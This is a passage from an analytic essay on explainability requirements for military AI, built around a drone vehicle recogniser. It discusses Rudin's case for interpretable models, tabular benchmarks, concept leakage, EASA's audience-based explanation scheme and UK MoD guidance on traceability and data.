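The comparison shows that people can learn to predict what they cannot explain. But a handler gets to know a dog over years in which the dog changes slowly, whereas a developer can replace a network's weights overnight. After an update, the vehicle recogniser might make new mistakes while its display looks the same, and the operator's experience with the old version would be misleading. The operator also has less information than a dog handler, because the recogniser shows only a label and a confidence figure, while the handler can observe the dog's posture and movements.

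Wood gives the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people, after the ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system was not opaque in principle, and Wood attributes the disaster to failures of teamwork, including overconfidence in the system and poor communication between units. Explainable software would not have prevented these failures. However, investigators must rule out the software as the cause before reaching such a finding, which is harder when nobody can explain its outputs.

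Wood still thinks designers and troubleshooters should have as much explanation as possible, because it helps them train a system and correct unwanted behaviour. This is a large concession, since it covers the developer before release and the investigator after an accident. He also assumes that states act in good faith, try to establish whether a new weapon is lawful, and set it to miss some real targets in order to avoid false ones. He leaves aside systems that keep learning in the field. He is therefore defending a cautiously configured, well-tested weapon with an expert handler, which requires much more than a high test score.

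### Medicine and human judgement

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. The philosopher Alex John London used this in 2019 to argue against putting explainability ahead of accuracy in medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Evidence that the drugs worked was enough to justify using them. London also argued that medical theories about causes are often incomplete, and that in such a field the ability to explain a result can matter less than the ability to produce it and check its accuracy.

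The analogy has limits in war. Researchers can test a drug in a controlled trial on the kind of patient who will later take it, and doctors can report side effects for decades afterwards, but a ministry cannot run a controlled trial of a weapon in a future war. An enemy also adapts to defeat a weapon, using decoys and camouflage, while most illnesses do not adapt to treatment, although some bacteria evolve resistance. London's argument fits military uses that resemble medicine, such as predicting engine failures, where cases are plentiful, conditions are fairly stable and errors are soon discovered.

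People are not good at explaining themselves either. Molly Kovite, a Red Cross lawyer and US Army reservist, collects psychological evidence of this in *I, Black Box* (2019). In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They gave reasons such as liking the box, and none mentioned the words. In another, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenter had switched the pictures. The subjects noticed only a quarter of the time, and those who did not notice readily explained a choice they had never made.

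Kovite connects this to an American air strike in Afghanistan in 2011. Soldiers reported men digging a fighting position, at least one with a weapon on his back. The people they saw were girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers had been attacked there every day of the previous week, which Kovite thinks made them more likely to see danger.

If armies accept soldiers' accounts despite such errors, it seems unfair to reject a well-tested machine because it cannot give one. Kovite nevertheless favours explainable AI, because commanders could correct a machine more easily than a person if it reported its real reasons. An unfaithful explanation would be no more useful than the students' remarks about the Tide box.

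### American policy on traceability

The United States has been moving towards reliance on testing. In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. Under one of these, traceability, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. The principle also calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation, which good records can supply. The 2023 political declaration later called for these too.

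*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, applies from design through testing to use and covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Wood cites it as a policy that explicitly treats explainability as relevant to developing and using such systems.

Later documents emphasise behaviour more. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) quotes the department's 2025 test guidebook, under which a sufficiently trustworthy model should "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and dependably avoid undesirable actions. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the department to refine its responsible AI frameworks.

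President Trump went further on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), but does not mention explainability or traceability. Reliability, for example, means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour, is the requirement closest to its inner workings, but engineers can shape that behaviour by retraining a network they cannot explain. The memorandum also orders standard TEVV methods and a plan for an AI test range, while commanders remain accountable for lawful use.

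The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* appeared. The Pentagon does not seem to have published it by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed under the directive, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much difference the rules have made.

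Suppliers may also have less say over how their models are used. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Such a policy would make it harder for a developer to withhold a model it considers too poorly understood for use in weapons.

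The Pentagon wants many more uncrewed systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command should reach initial capability by October 2027, and that its mission is to quickly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities." A force that buys cheap drones in bulk can hardly give each one the dedicated handler that Wood recommends, so it will depend even more on test results.

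### Whether the tests resemble the operation

All these arguments assume that the test conditions represent the operation. The British ministry expects testing to reveal a system's overall level of risk, but a trial measures that risk only for the mix of conditions the testers chose. The error rate in the field depends on the mix there:

field error rate = sum over all conditions of (share of field cases in that condition × error rate in that condition)

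Suppose the vehicle recogniser mislabels 5 per cent of vehicles by day and 30 per cent at dusk. If testers gather nine-tenths of their cases by day, they will report an overall error rate of 7.5 per cent. A brigade that meets four-fifths of its vehicles at dusk will see an error rate of 25 per cent with the same network. Testers who report each condition separately can predict this increase, but they cannot predict the effect of a condition they never thought of, such as snow.

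More daytime test flights make the estimate of a system's daytime error rate more precise, but they do not measure its error rate at dusk. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) treats exhaustive testing of AI as infeasible.

An enemy makes the problem worse. *White paper* (2026), on the transfer of civilian research to defence, contrasts benign test conditions with an adversary trying to break the system, and warns that operations can undermine an assurance case built on testing alone. An enemy who learns that the recogniser fails at dusk will move at dusk. The enemy then partly chooses the mix of conditions, so averages from earlier trials are a poor guide to that mix.

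The Ministry of Defence recognises much of this in JSP 936. A team that buys a civilian robot must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, and test for any loss of performance. The ministry does not expect AI to be reliable outside its operational design domain, or free of errors inside it. It therefore requires measures to limit a system's behaviour, for example by area, time or function.

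Such limits make it much easier to test under representative conditions, but allow fewer missions. They work only if somebody can tell when the system has left its domain. An operator can easily check the drone's height and the time of day, but may not notice that the lorries below carry a camouflage pattern the network will misread. Testers who knew which cues the network relied on could try such patterns in advance and tell the operator what to watch for.

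## The case for using only models that people can read

If a model is simple enough, testers can read which cues it uses instead of guessing them from its mistakes. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks decisions that deeply affect people's lives should rest on such models rather than on a black box with an explanation attached.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so every explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

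An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data.

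She also objects that COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). And a judge who knows something that is not on the form, such as how serious the present crime was, cannot work out how far to adjust a score whose calculation is hidden. A commander who knows that a field hospital has just moved into a village would have the same trouble with an opaque threat score.

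Rudin proposes a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require the supplier to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) would require the deployer to show that no readable model performs nearly as well, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. The idea takes a milder form in safety engineering, where Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems, recommends that developers consider readability when they choose a type of model.

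### Whether an incomplete explanation is a false one

An explanation can leave out part of a model and still be true, so Rudin's conclusion does not follow from her premise. She is right that a perfect copy of a model would be the model itself, which means any explanation must omit something. The statement "The turret raised the tank score more than anything else in this picture" omits nearly all of the network's arithmetic, but it may be true, and an engineer can test it by painting out the turret and running the network on the edited picture.

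Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) make a related reply in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons often do not match how they reached a judgement. An approximate explanation could likewise help a user predict how a system's output will change when the input does. Hatherley and colleagues concede that such explanations may not reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue. That is the failure that matters most if the vehicle recogniser has learned to detect snow.

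Rudin's argument still holds in one respect: a readable model's explanation is the calculation itself, so nobody has to check whether the two match. Post-hoc explanations do need that check, separately for each method and each kind of model, and the evidence that existing methods pass it is mixed.

Even readable models need explanation. *No silver bullet*, an article on such models, argues that the reasons a person reads off a decision tree or rule list can be correct but include conditions that made no difference. For example, if the ninth rule in a list produced a label, a person reading the list would cite the failure of all eight earlier rules, although perhaps only two of them mattered. The article proposes having a program compute a correct reason with no unnecessary conditions, which it can do quickly for trees and lists.

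### Points, rules and curves

A scoring system adds up a few whole numbers, so anyone can see what difference a factor such as age made and object to it. Rudin gives one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Two or more prior arrests add a point, being between 18 and 24 adds a point, and being 40 or over subtracts one. Two further items concern other arrests. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither of which falls under those further items, scores 1 + 1 = 2, which the table converts to a risk of 73.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 1 − 1 = 0, or 26.9 per cent.

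A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first match decides. One that Rudin describes has three rules about age, sex and prior offences, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program chose the rules from data by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search is generally hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but the program found the best list for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute.

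On those data, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. However, this result is little evidence about learned models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, so its opacity came from secrecy rather than complexity.

Additive models are more flexible. Each input has its own curve, learned from data, and the output is a starting value plus the height of each curve:

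score = starting value + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + …

A readable model might predict whether a vehicle's engine will fail within a month. It starts at −3.0 and adds a value from each input's curve. For one vehicle, the curves give +1.2 for hours since overhaul, +0.8 for vibration and −0.1 for oil temperature, so the total score is −1.1. The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) converts that to a risk of 25 per cent. A mechanic can look at the vibration curve and ask why it dips in the middle, which may expose a faulty sensor. The best-known version of this kind of model, the explainable boosting machine, also allows some terms for pairs of inputs, which people can inspect as heatmaps.

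Rudin found the same benefit when her team predicted electrical failures under New York's streets from records dating back to the 1890s. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The larger improvements came after the team interpreted the results, which exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been produced.

### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

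The statistician Leo Breiman thought in 2001 that accuracy usually required complexity. He had also noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Rudin and her colleagues use the Rashomon effect to argue against his view that accuracy usually requires complexity.

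Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a class whose loss on the training data is close to the lowest:

loss(model) ≤ loss(best model) + θ

If the best engine model is wrong 12 per cent of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 13 per cent of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in the set.

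The argument then has to assume that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. If a ball of radius δ fits inside the region of accurate models, the simple model near the ball's centre is also accurate. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends this by counting how many separate balls fit, since each contains at least one simple model. A larger region must therefore contain more models that are both simple and accurate.

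Semenova and colleagues also give numbers for an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1 per cent of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 has at least a 99 per cent chance of containing a good one. If only 0.1 per cent are good, the sample has to be about ten times larger. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. Nobody can measure the set of good models (the Rashomon set) for future cases, which matters most, so they suggest an easier test. If several different standard methods score about the same on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a readable model is worth searching for.

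In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets (groups of different models with similar accuracy) to noise. Two engines with identical readings can have different outcomes, so no model can predict almost perfectly, and many can do equally well. Image recognition differs because the correct answer, such as whether a picture contains a chair, does not vary for a given picture. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, but writes that on many noisy problems they have not "made a dent".

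### Accuracy on tables of measurements

Several comparisons support her where the data are a table of measured variables. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared methods on a health survey. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large neural network for tables. The researchers had decided in advance to ignore differences under 0.005. The readable model took a tenth of a second to score the 88,413 people in the test data, while the neural network took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor, a difference that would matter on a small drone.

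*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares models on 40 datasets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine had the highest mean (0.9188), ahead of two tree-combining methods, LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168), but its lead comes from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, it practically tied with LightGBM, as their means work out to about 0.908 and 0.909 respectively.

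A larger benchmark is less favourable. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. It ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a method 400 points ahead of another is expected to beat it on ten datasets for every one it loses. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints the standings of 99 methods as of the end of October. The last column below shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, as a percentage of the listed method's error, averaged across datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines this measure.

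| Method | Type | Elo | Average shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Many combined trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive, readable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | Many combined trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model | Readable | 988 | 33.8% |

The additive model is close to LightGBM and well ahead of the linear one, as Rudin would expect. Her remark about neural networks no longer holds, though. The leading models are now networks pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones, that predict on a new table from labelled examples without further training. By the Elo formula, Kumo-Tabular should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 98 datasets in 100. Elo counts a tiny win the same as a large one, but the last column shows that not all the wins are tiny.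 If the additive model had an AUC of 0.90, a fifth less error would mean an AUC of about 0.92.

The ratings for LightGBM, the boosting machine and the linear model also come from averaging several versions of each with different settings, and this averaging makes a readable model harder to read. With a single chosen setting, the boosting machine's rating is 1,220.

Neither result settles what a defence ministry should buy, partly because Erickson and colleagues left out data whose patterns shift over time, as patterns in military data usually do. A companion benchmark, BeyondArena, includes data split by date or by group, but the linear model is the only plainly readable method among its 41 entries, and it trails the leader there too.

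A ministry also cannot choose one readable form of model and keep to it, so developers have to try several. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were the most accurate at predicting quantities. For sorting cases into two classes, no ranking of the methods held from one dataset to the next, and the best method could not be predicted from a dataset's properties.

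Rudin's weaker proposal fits this evidence well. For engine failures, spare parts or radar tracks described by speed, height and heading, the ministry could ask a supplier to report the accuracy of the best readable model alongside that of its own. Sometimes the two will be equally accurate, and the ministry should then choose the readable one. Where the supplier's model makes a fifth fewer errors, the ministry has to decide whether readability is worth the additional errors, which depends on who they would hurt.

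### Images, sound and language

The assumption behind the Rashomon argument fails for images. No short rule about individual pixels comes close to matching a good vehicle recogniser, because the same pixel may show a turret in one frame and sky in the next. Raw sonar recordings have the same problem, as does text, because a word's meaning changes with its context. A French industrial group that included Airbus, Thales and the state's arms procurement agency reached a similar view. The group's *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists linear models as easy to interpret but poor on complex problems, combined decision trees as inefficient on images, and neural networks as effective on such data.

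Researchers have therefore tried to make part of the network readable. Rudin describes prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. Ordinary layers first describe each region of the image. During training, a further layer selects typical parts for each class, such as the head of a particular bird species. The network then scores how closely the regions of a new image resemble these prototypes, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. A vehicle recogniser of this type might find a 0.9 match to a stored turret, weighted 2, and a 0.8 match to stored tracks, weighted 1.5, giving a tank score of 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0.

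According to Rudin, these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes researchers derived them from, though harder to train. The sum at the end is the calculation the network actually uses, not a later reconstruction, but the similarity scores come from the opaque layers. An operator can see that the network matched a region to a turret but not what made the two alike. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that compression artefacts people hardly notice could strongly change such scores.

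Concept bottleneck models base their predictions on named features instead of parts of pictures. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained networks to grade arthritis from knee X-rays in two steps. The first step scores features a radiologist would name, such as bone spurs, and the second predicts the grade from those scores alone. A doctor who disagrees about a bone spur can correct that score and see the grade change. The networks were as accurate as ordinary ones on the X-rays but made slightly more errors when identifying birds.

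A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a network that scored handwritten digits on only two concepts, whether the digit was a four and whether it was a five. They then removed all the fours and fives and had a second model predict from the two scores whether each remaining digit was odd or even. The second model did clearly better than chance, although the scores should have been useless for this task. Small differences between low scores, such as 0.02 and 0.05, had passed on information about the digit's shape. In the same way, a vehicle recogniser's "turret" score could pass on information about whether there was snow in the image, and an investigator who read the concept scores would be misled about the reason for a label.

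### Readable rules on top of a learned recogniser

Designers can still divide the vehicle recogniser into a learned part that reports what is visible and written rules that decide what to call it. The network would give scores between 0 and 1 for a few features, and the rules might run as follows:

1. If the score for a red cross or red crescent is 0.2 or more, show "possible ambulance" and ask the operator to look.
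2. Otherwise, if tracks and turret both score 0.8 or more, show "tank".
3. Otherwise, if tracks score 0.8 or more, show "possible armoured carrier".
4. Otherwise, if a cargo bed scores 0.8 or more, show "lorry".
5. Otherwise, show "unknown".

The second rule outputs "tank" for a frame that scores 0.03 for an emblem, 0.93 for tracks and 0.88 for a turret. Leakage is much less of a danger here than in a concept bottleneck, because people wrote the rules, and the rules give the same output whether a score is 0.02 or 0.05.

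A legal reviewer of this design can see that the emblem rule comes first and that its threshold is deliberately low, and can ask for a lower one. Testers can measure each feature detector separately. After a strike on an ambulance, an investigator could establish within minutes that the emblem scored 0.12 when the rule required 0.2, and the force could lower the threshold on every drone that day without retraining anything.

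The investigator could not tell why the emblem scored 0.12. Mud may have covered it, or the detector may have learned to detect emblems only on white vehicles. The "tracks" detector might likewise respond to churned ground, because most of the tracked vehicles in its training pictures stood in mud. The label would then be wrong even though the rules were clear.

The division also has drawbacks. People must mark every feature in the training images instead of only naming the vehicle, which adds to work that is already burdensome. Errors also accumulate. If the track and turret detectors are each right 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are right only about 90 per cent of the time. A single network might be more accurate because it could also use cues that nobody thought to list, such as the spacing of the wheels. An enemy who obtains the rules also learns which features to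 hide.

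## The case for setting requirements by stage and audience, from planning to training

Written rules can make the vehicle recogniser's last step readable, but the feature detectors beneath them stay opaque. Someone has to decide who needs an explanation of those detectors and how good it must be. One approach is to decide this before development starts, separately for each person who relies on the system, and to write the requirements into the contract alongside those for the drone's range and battery life.

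Several researchers and the European aviation regulator take some form of the view that requirements should depend on stage and audience. McDermid and colleagues, assurance researchers at the University of York, begin with the purpose of an explanation and the person who receives it. In his study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Arthur Holland Michel argues that how much understanding is enough depends on the person, the system and the mission. The regulator has gone furthest in turning the idea into objectives that an official can check.

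The main argument for setting requirements by stage and audience is that testers can check whether they are met. For example, a tester can check whether a lawyer can find in the documents how often a recogniser mistakes ambulances for military vehicles. Nobody can test a requirement that the recogniser be "explainable", because it does not specify who needs the explanation or why. The approach also lets a ministry accept some opacity, since it does not have to explain what caused a label if no decision depends on that cause.

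Setting requirements by stage and audience works only if the list of audiences is complete and the ministry acts on what it finds. When no method can give a reviewer or an operator what they need, the ministry has to narrow the system's use or choose another technology, because fielding the system anyway would leave the requirement with no effect.

### How the aviation regulator divides explanations

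The European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies civil aircraft and oversees air traffic systems. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes between the explanations two groups need. Engineers who build a system, certifiers and accident investigators need a detailed view of its design. People who use the system, including pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, need understandable information on how it reached a result, in time to act on it.

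EASA expects the applicant, usually the company seeking approval, to plan explanations for people other than the users in three steps. The applicant lists everyone in this group who needs an explanation, with their roles and expected expertise, then states what each of them needs, and then identifies methods that will meet those needs. A method may explain the whole model, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate a given part of a network, or a single output, for example by mapping the important pixels. The explanations should at least help to connect outputs to inputs, detect bias left in the trained model and show that the model has no unintended behaviours.

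The applicant decides how much explanation the user's task requires for each output. An explanation counts as relevant only if it lets the user judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. A pilot in an emergency should get a short explanation, and a novice may need more detail than an expert. EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail. That is risky because users who trust a system too much most need a reason to doubt it.

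The need also varies with how the system and the user share the work:

| Level | EASA's example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Display that points out other aircraft | Nothing beyond the existing rules for displays |
| 1B, assistance | Program that proposes a diversion route | Enough to decide whether to follow the proposal |
| 2A, cooperation | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to work alongside it |
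| 2B, collaboration | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to argue and negotiate with it |
| 3A, more autonomous | Several drones under one person on the ground | Enough to override it when necessary |
| 3B, fully autonomous | Flight with no human user | Nothing, because there is no user |

Developers and investigators still need explanations at every level. The vehicle recogniser resembles the 1A display as long as it only labels vehicles that the operator can also see. If the supplier adds recommendations about which vehicle to report first, the recogniser moves towards 1B, and the operator needs grounds for accepting or rejecting them.

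EASA calls explainability impractical without prior confidence that the model performs as intended. That confidence has to come from controlled data, training and testing. EASA also acknowledges that this process may reveal too little about the inner design of a neural network.

A weakness of the scheme is that the applicant draws up the list of needs. A supplier that finds explanation difficult has a motive to conclude that few people need it. A defence ministry could reduce this problem by having its legal reviewers and accident investigators write their own entries.

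The scheme is not yet law. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular branches of aviation, was planned for 2026 (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*) but had not appeared by September. In June EASA issued a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context".

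These rules would cover civil aviation, so a defence ministry would not have to follow them. Defence bodies do borrow from EASA's work, though. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) cites an earlier EASA concept paper for its definitions of complete and representative data.

### Planning and the choice of technology

Before anyone collects images, the official who approves the project needs to understand why it should use a learned model. For major and higher-risk systems, the Ministry of Defence wants a recorded and agreed argument that weighs the risks of AI against those of other approaches. For the vehicle recogniser, the alternatives might be a human analyst watching the video or a simpler program that only detects movement. A fair comparison would list the errors each option is likely to make and the questions about it that nobody will be able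 to answer afterwards.

The ministry's planning documents must also include steps to meet its ethical principles throughout the system's life. One of those principles is understanding, so a plan that leaves explanation until the end does not comply. The plan should set out which tools and standards the team will use, how it will agree on any departures from the plan, and how performance in service will be monitored.

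A plain statement of purpose is a useful planning record. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a specification from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, makes this statement the first part of "static explicability", its term for documentation from which a layperson can understand the main data flows and processing steps. ETSI uses "explicability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and static explicability is mostly transparency.

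ETSI requires the documents to give the system's purpose, including what the AI contributes to it; the origin of each data source and how the developers verified it; the role of each source; and the party liable for correcting or maintaining each element. The statement of purpose must be unambiguous and complete, so that readers don't need to consult other documents. ETSI strongly recommends, but does not require, a description of how the developers judged the quality of the data.

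Its example is a garden camera that identifies cats, dogs, foxes and badgers at night. A layperson who knows this purpose can walk a dog past the camera to see whether it reports a dog, and can check that it does not identify a deer as one of the four animals. A statement for the vehicle recogniser might read: "The program suggests a type for each vehicle in daytime pictures from the drone. It does not establish that a vehicle is a lawful target." A commander could understand that without training in computer science, and could notice that a later proposal to use the labels for automatic targeting went beyond it.

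At this stage there is no model yet, so the ministry cannot demand an account of which cues it relies on, but it can require the planners to say what they will do if the finished network is too opaque for one of its audiences. They might restrict the drone to tasks in which a person checks the picture to confirm every label.

### Requirements and the broken chain

For conventional software, engineers break the requirements for the whole drone into high-level requirements for what the program must do, and then into low-level requirements for how it must do it. They trace down from the requirements to confirm that the team has built and tested everything the customer asked for, and back up from the code to find which requirement each piece serves. Code that serves none may be a leftover or a hidden function, and they can investigate or remove it.

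Suppose a high-level requirement is that the program tell ambulances from armoured carriers in daylight. For conventional software, an engineer would then specify an emblem's colours, shape and minimum size in pixels. For a neural network, training replaces that step, so nobody writes down how the network should recognise an ambulance. According to the Ministry of Defence, traceability is often lost at this point in both directions.

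Engineers cannot trace the ambulance requirement down to the part of the network that meets it. Nor can they trace each weight back up to a requirement, so a response to snow will not show up as code that serves no requirement. The ministry concludes that it is difficult to ensure the software meets the system requirements passed to it, which increases risk.

The ministry says that if a team can break a high-level requirement into low-level ones, it should document and trace them as usual. In the recogniser, this would cover the code that cuts each frame to size and the rule that displays "unknown" below a set confidence level. For learned behaviour, the team must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement.

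For the ambulance requirement, a team might specify 2,000 pictures of ambulances from each season, a tenth of them with muddy or hidden emblems, and a heavy penalty during training for each ambulance the network misses. The team would argue that a network can do well on these pictures under this penalty only by learning what ambulances look like. This argument is reasonable, but it is not a proof. If most of the ambulances were photographed on paved roads, the network could learn to look for tarmac. An engineer who traces conventional code depends much less on anticipating every such possibility.

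The team can strengthen the argument by specifying more at this stage. Its high-level requirements must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data should be distributed across it. Each requirement should include a method for demonstrating that it has been met and a meaningful measure of acceptable performance. The team must also analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the data, and report new ones to the engineers responsible for the whole system. If ambulances could be mislabelled, for example, those engineers might require a second camera angle before the drone reports an armoured carrier.

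The assurer is the main reader of these records. An assurer can demand the argument, the data specification and the planned tests, but not low-level requirements for every part of the network, because no one could write them. In aviation, EASA likewise says that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next.

### Architecture and algorithm

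The choice of architecture determines how much of the system people can read, as in the design with written rules on top of learned detectors. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to trace the architecture to the requirements and to protect it against the failures identified in the hazard analysis. An assurer can therefore ask why a team chose one large network over separate detectors, and what happens elsewhere in the drone when the network fails.

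Developers next choose the training algorithm's settings and a measure for comparing versions of the model. The ministry recommends that they justify and document both choices. The measure needs particular attention because it can determine who is harmed by the model's errors.

Suppose that, on the same test pictures, version A of the recogniser mistakes three ambulances for armoured carriers and makes 60 lesser errors. Version B mistakes one ambulance and makes 100 lesser errors. If every error counts the same, A wins by 63 to 101. If an ambulance error counts as 50 lesser ones, the totals become

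A: 3 × 50 + 60 = 210

B: 1 × 50 + 100 = 150

and B wins. A legal reviewer does not need to understand the training algorithm to question the number 50, but does need to know that somebody chose it, who it was and why. A dated decision with a name on it would be enough.

Other design choices may have no reason behind them beyond a test score. Developers commonly choose the number of layers by trying several and keeping whichever scores best. An assurer cannot expect a theory of why 40 layers work better than 30 for lorries, but can demand a list of what the team tried. The number of attempts matters because the best of 200 may owe some of its score to luck on those particular test pictures. The ministry warns against tuning a design to maximise performance on training and test data, and wants evidence that the team has optimised it for the conditions it will meet in service.

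Teams must also justify each third-party software library they use and check that its output meets the requirements. This is a considerable burden for a small supplier, but it is ordinary software engineering and does not require anyone to interpret a network.

### Data

The data partly replace the low-level requirements, so the record of the data is the closest thing a learned model has to a design document. The Ministry of Defence says teams should demonstrate that their data are relevant to the intended behaviour, complete across the possible inputs, balanced between types of case, and accurate, which includes coming from sensors like those on the real system. Teams must also record the data's history from collection to use, and control changes to the data as strictly as changes to the AI itself.

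ETSI adds questions that a layperson can ask, such as what steps the developers took to look for bias, how they compensated for it and, where similar data sources were available, why they chose one over another. The developers might answer that most of the tank pictures came from a winter exercise because the army had no tanks to spare in summer. An assurer who reads that can ask for summer pictures before training begins. Preventing the network from learning to associate tanks with snow takes the least effort at this stage and doesn't require an explanation of the network.

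The record helps only if it includes the right details. A careful reader would infer the snow from the date and place of each picture, but might not from the exercise's code name alone.

Balance and completeness can conflict. Ambulances are rare, so the ministry suggests that rare types may need more than their natural share of the training data. But a test set with the same enlarged share gives a misleading picture of service. ETSI names two measures of accuracy that show the problem. Recall is the share of real ambulances that the recogniser finds, and precision is the share of its "ambulance" labels that are correct:

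precision = correct "ambulance" labels ÷ all "ambulance" labels

Suppose the recogniser finds 90 per cent of ambulances and mislabels 2 per cent of other vehicles as ambulances. In a test set of 1,000 vehicles with 200 ambulances, it labels 180 ambulances correctly and mislabels 16 other vehicles, so its precision is 180 ÷ 196, or 92 per cent. On a road where 50 vehicles in 10,000 are ambulances, it labels 45 ambulances correctly and mislabels 199 other vehicles. Precision falls to 45 ÷ 244, or 18 per cent, although the network has not changed. An operator told only the first figure would think the system had broken down. This is a good reason for the ministry's rule that requirements must state how the data are distributed.

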